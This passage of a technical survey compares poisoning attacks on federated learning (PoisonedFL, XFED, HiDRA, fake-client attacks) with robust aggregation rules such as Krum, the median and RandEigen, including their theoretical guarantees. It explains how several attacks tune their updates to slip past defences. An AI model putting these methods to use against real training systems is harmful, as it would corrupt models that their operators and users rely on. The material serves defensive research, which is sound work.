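To adjust c, the attacker checks how many parameters have moved in its chosen direction over the past 50 rounds. If the server had discarded all the malicious updates, about half would match by chance. With a million parameters, roughly 501,200 matches are enough to rule out chance at the 1% level, so even a slight influence is detectable. If there are fewer matches, the attacker multiplies c by 0.7, but never lowers it below 0.5. The attacker can find a size that the server will accept even if it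 knows nothing about the server's rule.

In the original tests, PoisonedFL raised the error on CIFAR-10 to 90% under MultiKrum, the median and the trimmed mean, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. The error reached 88.8% under FLTrust and 80.1% under FLAME, a defence that groups updates by direction, clips them and adds noise. Across five datasets and nine aggregation methods, including the plain average, PoisonedFL increased the error by 16 to 91 percentage points, and in 29 of the 45 combinations the model ended up close to random guessing or worse. A tailored attack did clearly better in one case, the trimmed mean on shopping records, where it raised the error to 70.0%, compared with 53.9% for PoisonedFL.

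PoisonedFL also poses a problem for the argument that choosing rules at random from a pool interrupts an attack. Interruptions help the defence if the attack has to succeed in consecutive rounds. PoisonedFL pushes in the same direction every round, so whatever gets through adds to what got through before, even if other rules blocked the attack in between. But the tests applied one defence at a time, so its effectiveness against a pool is unknown.

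*XFED* (2026) removes another requirement, coordination. In the other attacks, malicious clients usually send the same update or variations on it, so someone has to distribute it. In XFED, each malicious client works alone, as malware on a phone might. It computes its own honest update u and sends

u − μu/‖u‖, which equals (1 − μ/‖u‖)u.

If μ is larger than the length of u, this is the client's own update reversed. To choose μ, the client looks at how the shared model has changed in every round so far. For each parameter, it takes the median change plus four times the typical deviation from that median, and μ is the length of the resulting vector. These past changes are meant to indicate how much movement the server normally accepts.

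The table gives the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, from the XFED experiments. The experiments used 50 clients with similar data, a fifth of them malicious. The attackers saw only their own clients' updates.

| Attack | MultiKrum | Median | Trimmed mean | FLTrust | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues' tailored attack | 12.6 | 34.6 | 52.4 | – | – |
| *A Little Is Enough* | 22.4 | 18.8 | 38.6 | 8.7 | 62.2 |
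| Min-Max | 20.6 | 20.5 | 16.0 | 7.7 | 28.4 |
| Min-Sum | 18.2 | 19.5 | 17.2 | 6.9 | 28.2 |
| PoisonedFL | 3.5 | 38.2 | 50.9 | 6.1 | 8.9 |
| XFED | 21.9 | 26.1 | 51.2 | 8.8 | 67.5 |

XFED requires no knowledge of the rule and no contact between clients, yet it nearly matched the tailored attack on the trimmed mean and beat the tailored attack on MultiKrum. On MNIST, it caused losses of about 80 points under FLAME and FreqFed, and 5% malicious clients were enough to break both. MultiKrum and the median lost about 12 points each on MNIST with a fifth of the clients malicious. FLTrust withstood XFED best in most of the tests, probably because it relies on the server's own clean data, so malicious clients can't pass by resembling the others. The paper recommends FLTrust where such data exist and MultiKrum otherwise, as long as fewer than 20% of clients are malicious.

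The two papers report different results for PoisonedFL. In the original tests on CIFAR-10, it raised the error by 55 points under MultiKrum, 54 under FLTrust and 43 under FLAME. In the later tests, those three defences lost between 3.5 and 8.9 points, and MultiKrum lost less than 7 in seven of the eight settings. One possible reason is the number of rounds. PoisonedFL works by accumulation, so it needs many rounds, and the later CIFAR-10 runs lasted 255 while the original MNIST runs lasted more than 2,000. The original experiments also had far more clients, with somewhat more varied data. PoisonedFL defeats the median and the trimmed mean in both papers, but it is still unsettled whether it works against all robust rules.

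### When an attack meets the wrong rule

If one attack can defeat many rules, an attack designed for one rule should often work against others too. Fang and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a simple classifier of handwritten digits and 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The attacker saw only the malicious clients' data. The figures are error rates.

| Attack | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
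| None | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Made for Krum | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Made for the trimmed mean | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The same attack can defeat both the trimmed mean and the median, because both rules sort the values for each parameter and the same extreme values distort both. The attack made for the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum, presumably because updates with extreme values in every parameter are far from all the honest ones. The attack made for Krum has to stay close to honest updates, so it only slightly harmed the other two rules.

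Krum and the median have different worst attacks, but a pool of the two barely improves on the median alone, by the same calculation used for the invented damage table. Under the attack made for Krum, Krum loses 56 points and the median loses 5. Under the other attack, Krum loses 0 and the median loses 7. A server that always uses the median therefore loses at most 7 points, while the best random mix loses at most 6.8 on average. That mix uses Krum only about 3% of the time because Krum's worst loss is so much larger than the median's.

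The results in the XFED table are similar. Always using MultiKrum loses at most 22.4 points, under *A Little Is Enough*. The best mix of MultiKrum and the median still draws MultiKrum about 94% of the time, and its worst loss is 22.2 points. Adding the trimmed mean to the pool doesn't help, because it loses more than the other rules under both of the attacks that set this limit. A pool helps only if no single attack defeats all its rules, and Min-Max comes close to doing so. MultiKrum loses 20.6 points under Min-Max and the median loses 20.5, so no mix of the two can bring the worst loss much below that.

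These calculations are rough. They assume that the final loss under a mix of rules is the average of the losses under each rule, but alternating between rules may disrupt attacks that depend on persistence. They also cover only a few attacks. The 2021 tailored attack did more damage to MultiKrum in other tests, and if the median withstood that attack, mixing would help much more.

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues suggests that Krum, MultiKrum and Bulyan are another group of rules that fail together. On MNIST, with clients sending gradients, their average accuracies over all attacks on overall accuracy were 70.4%, 70.3% and 69.8% when clients held similar data, and 45.5%, 46.0% and 44.6% when the data differed. The median scored 91.9% and 52.3%, and FLTrust 95.4% and 88.3%. Similar averages don't prove that the rules fail under the same attacks, but MultiKrum and Bulyan both use Krum's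 distances to select updates, and Fang and colleagues found that attacks on Krum carry over to Bulyan. A pool of these three rules is probably little better than Krum alone.

### Do Krum and the median fail at different scales?

Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues accept that an attack may exist for every rule, but they argue that the rules are not all vulnerable to the same one. They know of no efficient method guaranteed to corrupt several rules at once. Their main example is Krum and the median, with the upper and lower limits on the scale ε described earlier.

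The ceiling for Krum is of the order of 1/√d, and the floor for the median is of the order of |1 − x|, where

x = s / (√(n − f − 1) × g).

Here s measures how much honest values vary in a single parameter, and g is the largest entry of the average honest gradient in absolute value. According to the paper, whenever x is at least 1 − 1/√d, the floor is above the ceiling, so no single scale defeats both rules.

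Dividing s by the square root of the number of honest clients gives roughly the random error that remains after averaging their updates, so an x of 1 means that this error is as large as the strongest entry in the gradient. For x to equal 1, honest values have to vary by about three times that entry with ten honest clients, as in most of the 2022 experiments, and by about 32 times with 1,000. The condition therefore holds only when honest updates are very noisy, and it gets harder to satisfy as the federation grows.

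The condition is slightly wrong. At x = 1, the lower limit for the median is zero, so the two ranges overlap. They separate only if x differs from 1 by more than 1/√d. For a model with a million parameters, this excludes only the values between 0.999 and 1.001, so the error hardly matters.

The limit for Krum has a more serious problem. It comes from Fang and colleagues' upper bound on λ, which divides the distances between updates by √d. If every parameter contributes its own share of variation, those distances also grow with √d, so the bound doesn't shrink as the model gets larger. The two limits also don't measure quite the same thing, because λ is the size of the push in each parameter, while ε is a multiple of the average honest update.

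The limit for the median can also fail. With the same 1,000 honest and 250 malicious clients, but a gradient of only 0.02σ in every parameter, x is about 1.6, which satisfies the stated condition. If the malicious clients send the honest average reversed and scaled by 0.1, their value in each parameter is very close to zero, near the middle of the honest values. Slightly under half of the honest values lie below it, so the 625th of the 1,250 values is a malicious one, and the median returns it. At the same scale, Krum also picks this reversed update, because it is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another.

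The model moves backwards at only a tenth of the honest speed, but it still learns nothing. This may partly explain why the median unexpectedly failed at the small scale in the 2022 CIFAR-10 tests. The example assumes many clients and independent, normally distributed noise. With ten honest clients and two malicious ones, the median would be a malicious value less often, so the two rules may well fail separately in small federations.

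Even where the ranges don't overlap, the result covers only one family of attacks and one pair of rules. *A Little Is Enough* shifts each parameter by its standard deviation rather than reversing the honest average, Min-Max can do the same, and PoisonedFL uses a random direction. A limit on ε doesn't apply to any of these attacks. The condition also doesn't cover Bulyan or the geometric median, the other two families in the 2022 pool. The cross-rule tests are better evidence that Krum and the median have different weaknesses, but they support a narrower claim, that an attack relying on extreme values can defeat the median and fail against Krum, while an attack that stays within the honest spread can hurt both.

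A pool might resist these attacks better if it included a rule such as FLTrust, which uses evidence other than the clients' updates. FLTrust lost less than 9 points under every attack in the XFED table. But a server with enough clean data to run it may have little reason to draw any of the other rules.

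## The case for one rule with a worst-case guarantee

The value of a pool of rules depends on which attacks exist, and nobody has a complete list. Some researchers therefore prefer to pick one rule and prove a limit on the damage that any attack can do to it, including an attack tailored to that rule. If the limit is low enough, the server needs only that rule. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) complained that work in the field relied on assumptions too different for anyone to compare the results, and that these assumptions could hide unexpected failures. They called for guarantees that cover the whole of training under realistic assumptions. Guerraoui, Gupta, Pinot, Allouah and others at EPFL have since developed much of the theory behind such guarantees.

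### The robustness coefficient

The limit is usually stated through the robustness coefficient, κ, which Zhao and colleagues applied to random pools. As Allouah and colleagues define it, a rule has coefficient κ if

‖output − honest mean‖² ≤ κ × variance of the honest updates

for every possible set of n updates and every choice of which n − f clients are honest. The variance here is the average squared distance between the honest updates and their mean. The malicious updates don't appear on the right-hand side, so an attacker can't raise the limit by sending larger or cleverer values.

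In the seven-client example, with both malicious clients sending 0, the honest updates had a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.30. Krum returned 0.2, so its squared error was 0.64, or 2.13 times the variance. The median returned 0.8, for a ratio of 0.13. The plain average had a ratio of 0.27, much better than Krum's, but it has no finite κ because a single malicious client can move it anywhere. One example can therefore establish a lower bound on κ, but an upper bound requires a proof that covers every input.

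The ratio of squared error to variance can be higher for the same seven numbers. Because the server doesn't know which clients are malicious, the definition also covers the case where the clients at 1.1 and 1.9 are malicious and the two at 0 are honest. The honest mean is then 0.4 and the variance 0.176. The median is still 0.8, so its squared error is 0.91 times the variance.

### The limit that no rule can beat

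Suppose 16 of 20 clients send 0 and four send 1. If the four that sent 1 are malicious, the honest updates have zero variance, so a rule with any finite κ must return exactly 0. But four of the clients that sent 0 might be malicious instead. The honest updates would then be twelve 0s and four 1s, with a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875. The rule receives the same input, so it still returns 0, and its squared error is 0.0625, a third of the variance.

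The same argument for any n and f shows that

κ ≥ f / (n − 2f).

With 20 clients, the limit is 0.33 if four are malicious and 2 if eight are.

When clients' data differ, this ambiguity causes an error that training can't remove. Suppose the model has one parameter, each client's data is best fit by the value that client sent, 0 or 1, and a client's gradient is the current parameter minus that value. If the server trains the parameter to 0, it has reached the honest clients' optimum in the first case, but in the second their average gradient still has size 0.25. More rounds don't help, because the server faces the same ambiguity in every round. Settling at 0.125 would leave an error of 0.125 in both cases, and any other value would have a larger error in one of them.

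For a server that uses a rule with coefficient κ, Allouah and colleagues proved that after T rounds the squared length of the honest average gradient is at most

4κG² + 4L × (starting loss − lowest possible loss) / T.

Here G² bounds the heterogeneity and L limits how quickly gradients change with the model's parameters. Only the second term shrinks as training continues. A smaller κ therefore lowers the guaranteed final error against every attack, which is the main reason to judge rules by κ.

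### How close the known rules come

A published κ is a proven upper bound, and any larger number would also be valid. One rule may therefore have a lower published κ than another only because its proof is tighter. To avoid this problem, Bareilles and colleagues define the optimal coefficient, κ*, as the smallest number that the ratio of squared error to variance never exceeds, over all inputs and all choices of honest clients. Each rule has exactly one κ*, but finding it requires matching upper and lower bounds.

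Their 2026 analysis gives the first proof that MultiKrum is robust in this sense. It also lowers Krum's upper bound slightly, from 6(n − f)/(n − 2f) to about 5.8 times the same fraction. For the version of MultiKrum that averages the n − f best updates, the upper bound is

((n − f)/(n − 2f)) × (√((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f))².

The table works out these bounds, and the ones that Allouah and colleagues proved for the other rules, for 20 clients.

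| Rule | 4 malicious, κ* at least | 4 malicious, κ* at most | 8 malicious, κ* at least | 8 malicious, κ* at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.33 | – | 2 | – |
| Trimmed mean | 0.33 | 2.7 | 2 | 36 |
| MultiKrum | 1.33 | 4.4 | 2 | 17.3 |
| Median, geometric median | 1.29 | 7.1 | 3 | 36 |
| Krum | 1.29 | 7.8 | 3 | 17.5 |

MultiKrum's lower figure comes from an input with four clients at −1, twelve at 0 and four just below 1. MultiKrum drops the four at −1 and returns about 0.25. If the clients near 1 are malicious, the honest mean is −0.25, and the squared error is 1.33 times the variance of the honest clients' values. When fewer than a third of the clients are malicious, the same construction gives a ratio of 4f/(n − 2f), which is four times the limit for any rule.

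Krum's lower figure comes from a nearly even split, with eleven clients at 0 and nine at 1. Krum returns 0. If four of the clients at 0 are malicious, the honest mean is 0.56 and the squared error is 1.29 times the honest clients' variance. The median and the geometric median also return 0 on this input, so they have the same figure.

The analysis only weakly supports practitioners' preference for MultiKrum over Krum. MultiKrum has a lower upper bound, but the ranges overlap, so Krum's true coefficient could still be smaller. When malicious clients are rare, MultiKrum's upper bound is lower only if it averages more than about 17% of the updates. The lower bounds can also be raised. For seven clients with two malicious, the general formula implies that Krum's κ* is at least 1.5, but the example above already gives 2.13. (Bareilles and colleagues count Krum's neighbours slightly differently,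 but their version also returns 0.2 in that example.) Bareilles and colleagues leave the exact coefficients of the trimmed mean and both medians as an open problem.

### What the coefficient implies for a pool

Zhao and colleagues' bound for choosing an aggregation rule at random is the average of the rules' coefficients, weighted by the probability of choosing each, so adding a weaker rule worsens the bound. With 20 clients, four of them malicious, the trimmed mean alone has a proven coefficient of 2.7. Choosing evenly between the trimmed mean and the median raises the coefficient to 4.9, and adding Krum raises it to 5.9.

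The bound also holds only on average. Allouah and colleagues urge researchers to seek guarantees that hold with near certainty and to avoid unnecessary randomness. They are criticizing the random grouping of updates before aggregation, but the same objection applies to choosing a rule at random.

A pool can do better than this bound if its rules have different worst cases, as in the earlier damage table. But some inputs are bad for several rules at once. On the split of eleven 0s and nine 1s, Krum, the median and the geometric median all return 0, so a pool of the three has a coefficient of at least 1.29, whatever probability it gives each rule. On the input that gives the universal limit, every rule with a finite κ returns the same answer, so choosing among them at random can't help.

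A pool can therefore gain at most the gap between its best single rule and f/(n − 2f). For the trimmed mean with four malicious clients out of 20, that gap is at most a factor of eight and may be zero. Nobody knows how much of that factor comes from real attacks and how much from a loose proof, so the theory neither rules out a useful pool nor shows that one exists.

### When honest clients differ too much

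The guarantee says little if honest clients' gradients vary enormously, and a fixed bound G² may not exist at all. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give a two-client example of fitting a straight line through the origin. One client's gradient equals the slope θ and the other's is always 0, so their variance is θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ does. They replace the fixed bound with

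variance of the honest gradients ≤ G² + B² × (length of the average gradient)².

In the two-client example, G can be 0 and B² is 1.

Under this weaker assumption, they proved that no method can offer a guarantee once the malicious share reaches 1/(2 + B²). If B² is 1, that limit is a third of the clients instead of the usual half. The guarantee for a rule with coefficient κ also requires κB² to be below 1. With four malicious clients out of 20, the best possible rule would tolerate any B² below 3, but the trimmed mean's proven coefficient covers only values below about 0.37.

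In a 2023 test on handwritten digits, each client held examples of a single digit, and the malicious clients sent reversed updates. The server used Krum, the trimmed mean, the median or the geometric median. Under all four rules, training failed consistently once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious, even though the server first mixed each update with its nearest neighbours. The test supports the theoretical claim that the real threshold can be far below one half. It also weakens the case for pooling these four rules, since they all failed in the same range.

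The bound can stop being useful at about the same point. In a regression test with 20 honest clients, once malicious clients made up more than a quarter of the total, the predicted error exceeded the loss at the start of training, so even an untrained model would have met the guarantee. Allouah and colleagues attribute the gap to constant factors in their proof, because the measured error followed a curve of similar shape. That seems a fair defense of the theory, but it doesn't help an operator who needs to know what accuracy to expect.

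### What the server has to know

Several rules need an estimate of the number of malicious clients. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, analyzed the effect of a wrong estimate. If the estimate is too low, the rule can lose its guarantee completely. Suppose a server with 20 clients trims the four highest and four lowest values, based on an estimate of four malicious clients, but five are malicious and all send 1,000,000. One of those values remains after trimming and adds about 83,000 to the average of the twelve values left.

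Guessing too high costs less. If f̂ is the number of malicious clients that the rule is built to withstand and f is the true number, no such rule can have a coefficient below

f̂ / (n − f − f̂).

With 20 clients, four of them malicious, this minimum is 0.33 for a correct guess of the number of malicious clients and 1 for a guess of eight. Chen and colleagues also showed that a version of Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing comes within a constant factor of the minimum, although the proven factor is 84.

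The median and the geometric median don't use an estimate of the number of malicious clients, but the formula still applies to them with f̂ = 9, because both withstand up to nine malicious clients out of 20. Their coefficient is therefore at least 1.29 even if only four clients are malicious. The problem isn't a reason to prefer a pool over a single rule, because MixTailor's server also needs an upper bound on the number of malicious clients, and any rule in the pool that relies on too low an estimate can fail when the server draws it.

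Some guarantees depend on quantities that are even harder to observe. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) derives a coefficient for centred clipping, which is 4 when a fifth of the clients are malicious and about 79 when two fifths are. The proof sets the clipping length from the honest variance and the distance between the reference point and the honest mean, neither of which the server knows. In practice the server picks a length by other means, so the guarantee doesn't contradict the 2022 attack that lowered centred clipping's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nearly 35 points.

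Wang and colleagues also found that distant malicious updates pull the result of centred clipping away from the true honest mean even when it starts there, because the rule shortens those updates but still counts them. They propose ignoring any update beyond the threshold. According to their analysis, the resulting rule stays robust even if the server always assumes that about half the clients are malicious, though the server still has to estimate a suitable threshold.

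### Whether a lower bound means a better rule

If κ is a useful guide to choosing a single rule, rules with a lower κ should do better under attack. Allouah and colleagues' 2023 experiments on MNIST allow a rough check. They used 17 clients with very different data, made four of them malicious, and tested five attacks. The table lists each rule's proven upper bound on κ for this setting and its worst accuracy. Without malicious clients, accuracy was 98.0%.

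| Rule | Upper bound on κ | Lowest accuracy (%) | Attack responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 3.9 | 27.5 | Reversed updates |
| Geometric median | 8.3 | 57.9 | Reversed updates |
| Median | 8.3 | 19.5 | Inner product manipulation |
| Krum | 8.4 | 10.2 | *A Little Is Enough* |

The bounds were a poor guide to the rules' worst results. The geometric median and the median have the same bound, but their worst results differ by 38 points, and the trimmed mean did much worse than the geometric median despite a bound less than half as large. Scores for several of these entries varied by around 10 points between runs, which is too little to explain gaps of this size. A worst-case bound also covers inputs that none of the five attacks produced, so the ranking could change under an untried attack.

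The results support using a single rule if the operator can find the right one. The geometric median had the highest accuracy of the four under every attack except inner product manipulation, where the trimmed mean was 4 points higher. Under reversed updates, the geometric median scored 57.9% and the other three rules scored lower. If choosing a rule at random from a pool gives roughly the average of the rules' accuracies, combining the geometric median with any of the others would have lowered the worst result.

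### An attack on the computation

Even a small κ allows large errors in large models, because the variance of honest updates adds up over all the parameters. For 20 clients, four of them malicious, the best possible κ is 0.33. If honest updates have standard deviation σ in each of a million parameters, this κ allows the output to be 577σ from the honest mean. The earlier attack that shifts every parameter by half a standard deviation moves an update only 500σ from that mean, so a server could return the malicious update and still satisfy the strongest guarantee of this kind.

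But much of this variation is random noise, because clients usually compute gradients from small samples of their data. When clients send running averages of their gradients, the error from noise fades during training, leaving only the error from heterogeneity. Statisticians have also designed rules with a stricter guarantee, which depends on the largest variance along any single direction rather than the total variance. In the example, that would limit the error to the order of σ.

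These stricter rules find the direction in which the updates vary most and give less weight to updates that lie far out in that direction. They repeat this until the largest variance falls below a threshold. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023) point out in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* that the exact computation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters. With 10,000 parameters, it takes about 150 seconds on one processor core. Practical versions therefore split each update into chunks of about 1,000 parameters and filter each chunk separately.

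The HiDRA attack exploits the fact that the filter checks updates in chunks. In each chunk, the malicious clients all send the same values, shifted against the honest mean as far as the variance threshold allows, so the filter removes none of them. With a fifth of the clients malicious and the usual threshold, each chunk's average moves by about 0.9 standard deviations, which is within the guarantee for one chunk. But a network with 1.7 million parameters has 1,700 chunks, and their combined shift is about 41 (√1,700) times as large.

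In the 2023 tests, 20 of 100 clients were malicious and all clients held similar data. HiDRA cut accuracy from 94% to 7% on MNIST and by 62 points on CIFAR-10, whereas older attacks reduced it by less than 5 points. When the attacker saw only its own clients' updates, accuracy fell by 86 points on MNIST and 26 on CIFAR-10. The proof for the original rule still holds, but nobody was using that rule. Mixing in the median or the trimmed mean would not restore the stricter guarantee, because their error bounds also grow with the square root of the number of parameters.

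Choudhary and colleagues thought the computing problem would be hard to avoid for any deterministic rule meant for all kinds of data, and suggested that randomised defences might do better. Two of them later helped to build RandEigen, which Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*. RandEigen uses a fast randomised method to estimate the direction of greatest variance, so it doesn't need to split updates into chunks. It stops filtering when the largest variance stabilises, which removes the fixed threshold that HiDRA targets. Its running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the updates. In tests it withstood ten attacks, including HiDRA, and reduced accuracy by at most 2% when there was no attack.

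RandEigen restores the case for a single rule, but with limitations. Its proof covers a malicious share below one twelfth, although the rule still worked in tests at one fifth. The guarantee also holds on average over the server's random choices, which the attacker must not be able to predict, so RandEigen relies on a secret much as a random pool does. Lee and colleagues add that limiting the error in each round may not stop an attack that stays within the limit and does its damage over many rounds.

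## How much attackers know and control in deployed systems

Most of the tests described so far give the attacker between a tenth and a third of the clients. Gboard has about a billion installations, so a quarter of its clients would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argued that such assumptions make published attacks a poor guide to large deployments, where simple defences are enough. If they are right, the operator of a large system has little reason to maintain a pool of rules. (Two of the four authors worked at Google, which runs Gboard.)

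### Two realistic attackers

Shejwalkar and colleagues sorted attackers by whether they alter updates or only training data, whether they can see the shared model, and whether they keep adjusting the attack during training. The researchers considered two of the eight combinations realistic.

A model-poisoning attacker breaks into devices and sends any updates it likes. It sees the shared model whenever the server picks one of its devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume it can compromise at most 0.01% of clients. A data-poisoning attacker only plants false examples on devices, and does so once, before training starts. Shejwalkar and colleagues set its limit higher, at 0.1% of clients, because it doesn't have to break into the training software.

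These limits come from surveys and discussions among specialists, not from counts of real attacks. The supporting argument is financial. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, rent a network of hijacked devices, or build one. It would also need engineers to keep its code compatible with the app, and the same access would probably earn more through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider who could reach a tenth of the clients could probably control the server too, and no aggregation rule protects against an attacker who controls the server.

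Both attackers know the server's aggregation rule, so the case for simple defences doesn't rely on secrecy.

The 2021 tests divided the FEMNIST handwriting samples among 34,000 clients, the CIFAR-10 photographs among 1,000 and a set of shopping records among 5,000. The server picked 25 or 50 clients per round. The model-poisoning attacker trained the shared model to increase its error, then scaled the resulting update to do the most damage possible under the aggregation rule. The data-poisoning attacker gave its devices large numbers of mislabelled examples. The table shows accuracy in per cent when the server used a plain average.

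| Task | No attack | False data on 0.1% of clients | Harmful updates from 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Shopping records | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

(The FEMNIST figures are uncertain. Elsewhere the same paper puts the losses at about 5 points for false data and 2 for harmful updates.)

A plain average did well in the tests even though one malicious client can move it anywhere. Shejwalkar and colleagues explain that most rounds include no malicious client. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of them malicious, one appears about once in 200 rounds. Its update is then large enough to ruin the model, but the tests recorded the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training. The figures for harmful updates therefore seem to show mainly how accurate the model was before a malicious client first took part.

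According to the same paper, production servers may use up to 5,000 clients per round. At that size, about 39% of rounds would include a malicious client, and a plain average would fail almost at once. The tests therefore support using simple defences much more strongly than using none.

The simplest of these is norm bounding, which shortens any update longer than a threshold τ to length τ and then averages. It works like centred clipping with the reference point fixed at zero. It also takes little computation, whereas MultiKrum would have to compare about 12.5 million pairs of updates in a round of 5,000 clients. At the realistic shares of malicious clients, no attack made norm bounding, MultiKrum or the trimmed mean lose more than about 1 point. The same was true in most settings with 1% of clients malicious. But in a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, norm bounding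 lost up to 5 points while the other two rules lost nothing.

Adding a robust aggregation rule could easily do more harm than these attacks. On CIFAR-10 with no attacker, Krum reached 46.9% accuracy, compared with 86.6% for plain averaging.

### A few institutions instead of many phones

Some federations consist of a small number of hospitals or banks, usually no more than 100, that all take part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely in these federations because the clients work under contract and maintain their software professionally. In tests, the researchers found that false data had no effect, even with plain averaging.

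This argument concerns how likely a break-in is and has little bearing on how much damage one would do. In a federation of ten hospitals, one compromised hospital is 10% of the clients and participates in every round. The 2022 tests of random pools used 12 clients, which is far closer to this situation than to Gboard. If a pool of rules is useful anywhere, it is probably in small federations that can't fully trust their members.

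### Fake clients

The 0.01% limit also assumes that the operator keeps out fake clients. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, accept this assumption for apps like Gboard and Siri but not for every application, and especially not for those built on third-party code. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* points out that an attacker can simulate many Android phones on one laptop.

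Fake clients are easy to create but have no real data, so the attacker can't easily estimate what honest updates look like. Mozaffari and colleagues combined fake clients with compromised real ones. Their attacker takes over a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data, and gives the generated images to its fake clients. It then uses the fake clients to compute the 2021 tailored attack.

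They priced a hijacked device at $1 and assumed that one in a hundred has the target application and real data. On these assumptions, an attacker has to buy 10,000 devices to get 100 real clients. The table gives the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, when 10% of clients were malicious in a federation that started with 1,000 real clients.

| Rule | 112 fake clients ($112) | 1 real, 110 fake ($111) | 5 real, 106 fake ($500) | 100 real clients ($10,000) |
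|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 27.0 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.0 |
| Norm bounding (τ = 0.5) | 26.3 | 29.4 | 34.1 | 37.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 39.8 | 54.2 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| MultiKrum | 1.3 | 35.2 | 47.8 | 49.3 |

An attacker spending $500 did almost as much damage as one spending $10,000. MultiKrum withstood fake clients when the attacker knew nothing about the data, but five real clients were enough to defeat it. The attack needed the image generator to do this. When the attacker instead copied the five clients' data to the fake ones, MultiKrum lost only 6.5 points.

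Norm bounding also did badly, because malicious clients gain influence towards the end of training. Honest updates get shorter as training converges and eventually fall below the threshold, while malicious updates stay at the maximum permitted length. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 2.0 increased accuracy without an attack from 78.9% to 83.7%, but it also increased the accuracy lost to the 100 compromised clients from 37.1 to 73.7 percentage points.

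The two studies don't really conflict. Simple defences held when up to about 1% of clients were malicious and failed at 10%, so the operator's control over who can join matters more than its choice among these rules. The cost of an attack also depends on the size of the federation. To make up a tenth of all clients in a system with a billion genuine ones, an attacker would need to add about 111 million fake clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that a provider with millions of fake accounts should fix its admission checks before it deploys federated learning.

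Some systems check more than a client's identity. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Intel's OpenFL, which can run each client's training inside protected hardware so that the server can verify the client's code before accepting its update. This should stop a client from sending an invented update, but not from training on false data.

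### What deployed systems can compute

The 2021 and 2024 studies both state that averaging was the only aggregation rule in practical use. This is slightly misleading for Gboard, whose training has included something close to norm bounding for several years. The system shortens long updates and adds random noise to the total to provide differential privacy, a guarantee that no one person's data can noticeably change the model.

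Google first used this method for a deployed model in February 2022, for Spanish next-word prediction, according to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023). A year later, all new language models in Gboard had to use it. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports more than twenty deployed models trained this way, two of them also with secure aggregation.

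Secure aggregation is a serious obstacle to most robust rules. As *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) explains, each pair of clients shares a random mask, and the masks cancel when the server adds everything up. Suppose clients A, B and C have the updates 1, 2 and 4. A and B share the mask 50, A and C share 20, and B and C share 7. In each pair, one client adds the mask and the other subtracts it:

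A sends 1 + 50 + 20 = 71

B sends 2 − 50 + 7 = −41

C sends 4 − 20 − 7 = −23

With secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the clients' updates. It can calculate the average from that sum, but it can't find the median, run Krum or notice that one update is unusually long. Large systems would otherwise rely on a simple defence, shortening any update that is too long, but here the clients have to do this themselves. A hijacked phone can skip that step unless the protocol also makes it prove its update's length.

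Recent work describes this as an open problem. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) calls it unclear whether the median, the trimmed mean or MultiKrum can work with existing secure aggregation, which mostly handles sums. The proposed solutions tend to suit one kind of rule each:

- *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) combines private computation with nearest-neighbour mixing and a robust rule.
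- *Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* (2026) computes a private majority vote on whether each parameter should go up or down.
- *LiBRA* (2026) has each client send a small fingerprint of its model's outputs, C² numbers for a task with C classes, and compares those instead of full updates. With ten classes that is 100 numbers per client.

A server using a pool of quite different aggregation rules might need a separate protocol for each, and clients could probably tell which protocol they were running.

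An enclave, which is protected hardware on the server, avoids this difficulty because a program inside it can examine individual updates without revealing them to the operator. *Private Computation Space* (2026), a federated system for agriculture, uses enclaves instead of cryptographic protocols because the protocols require more computation.

In the new Gboard system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones upload encrypted training data once, and all the training takes place in enclaves on Google's servers. The phones no longer compute updates, so attackers have no update to tailor. Attackers can still upload false data, but *XFED* notes that such attacks have had very little effect on overall accuracy. Enclaves also have known security weaknesses.

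### Hiding the pool

The new Gboard system also publishes its training program in a public log so outsiders can check the privacy guarantee. For robustness, however, Zhao and colleagues argued in 2024 that a server should hide both its pool of aggregation rules and the rule it draws in each round.

An attacker who knows the pool and the draw probabilities can test every attack in advance and use the one that does the most damage on average. If the pool is secret, the attacker has to guess, and the expected damage is an average over the attacks, weighted by how likely the attacker is to choose each. That average can't exceed the maximum, so hiding the pool can't help the attacker. Zhao and colleagues describe this as reducing the damage from a maximum level to an expectation level.

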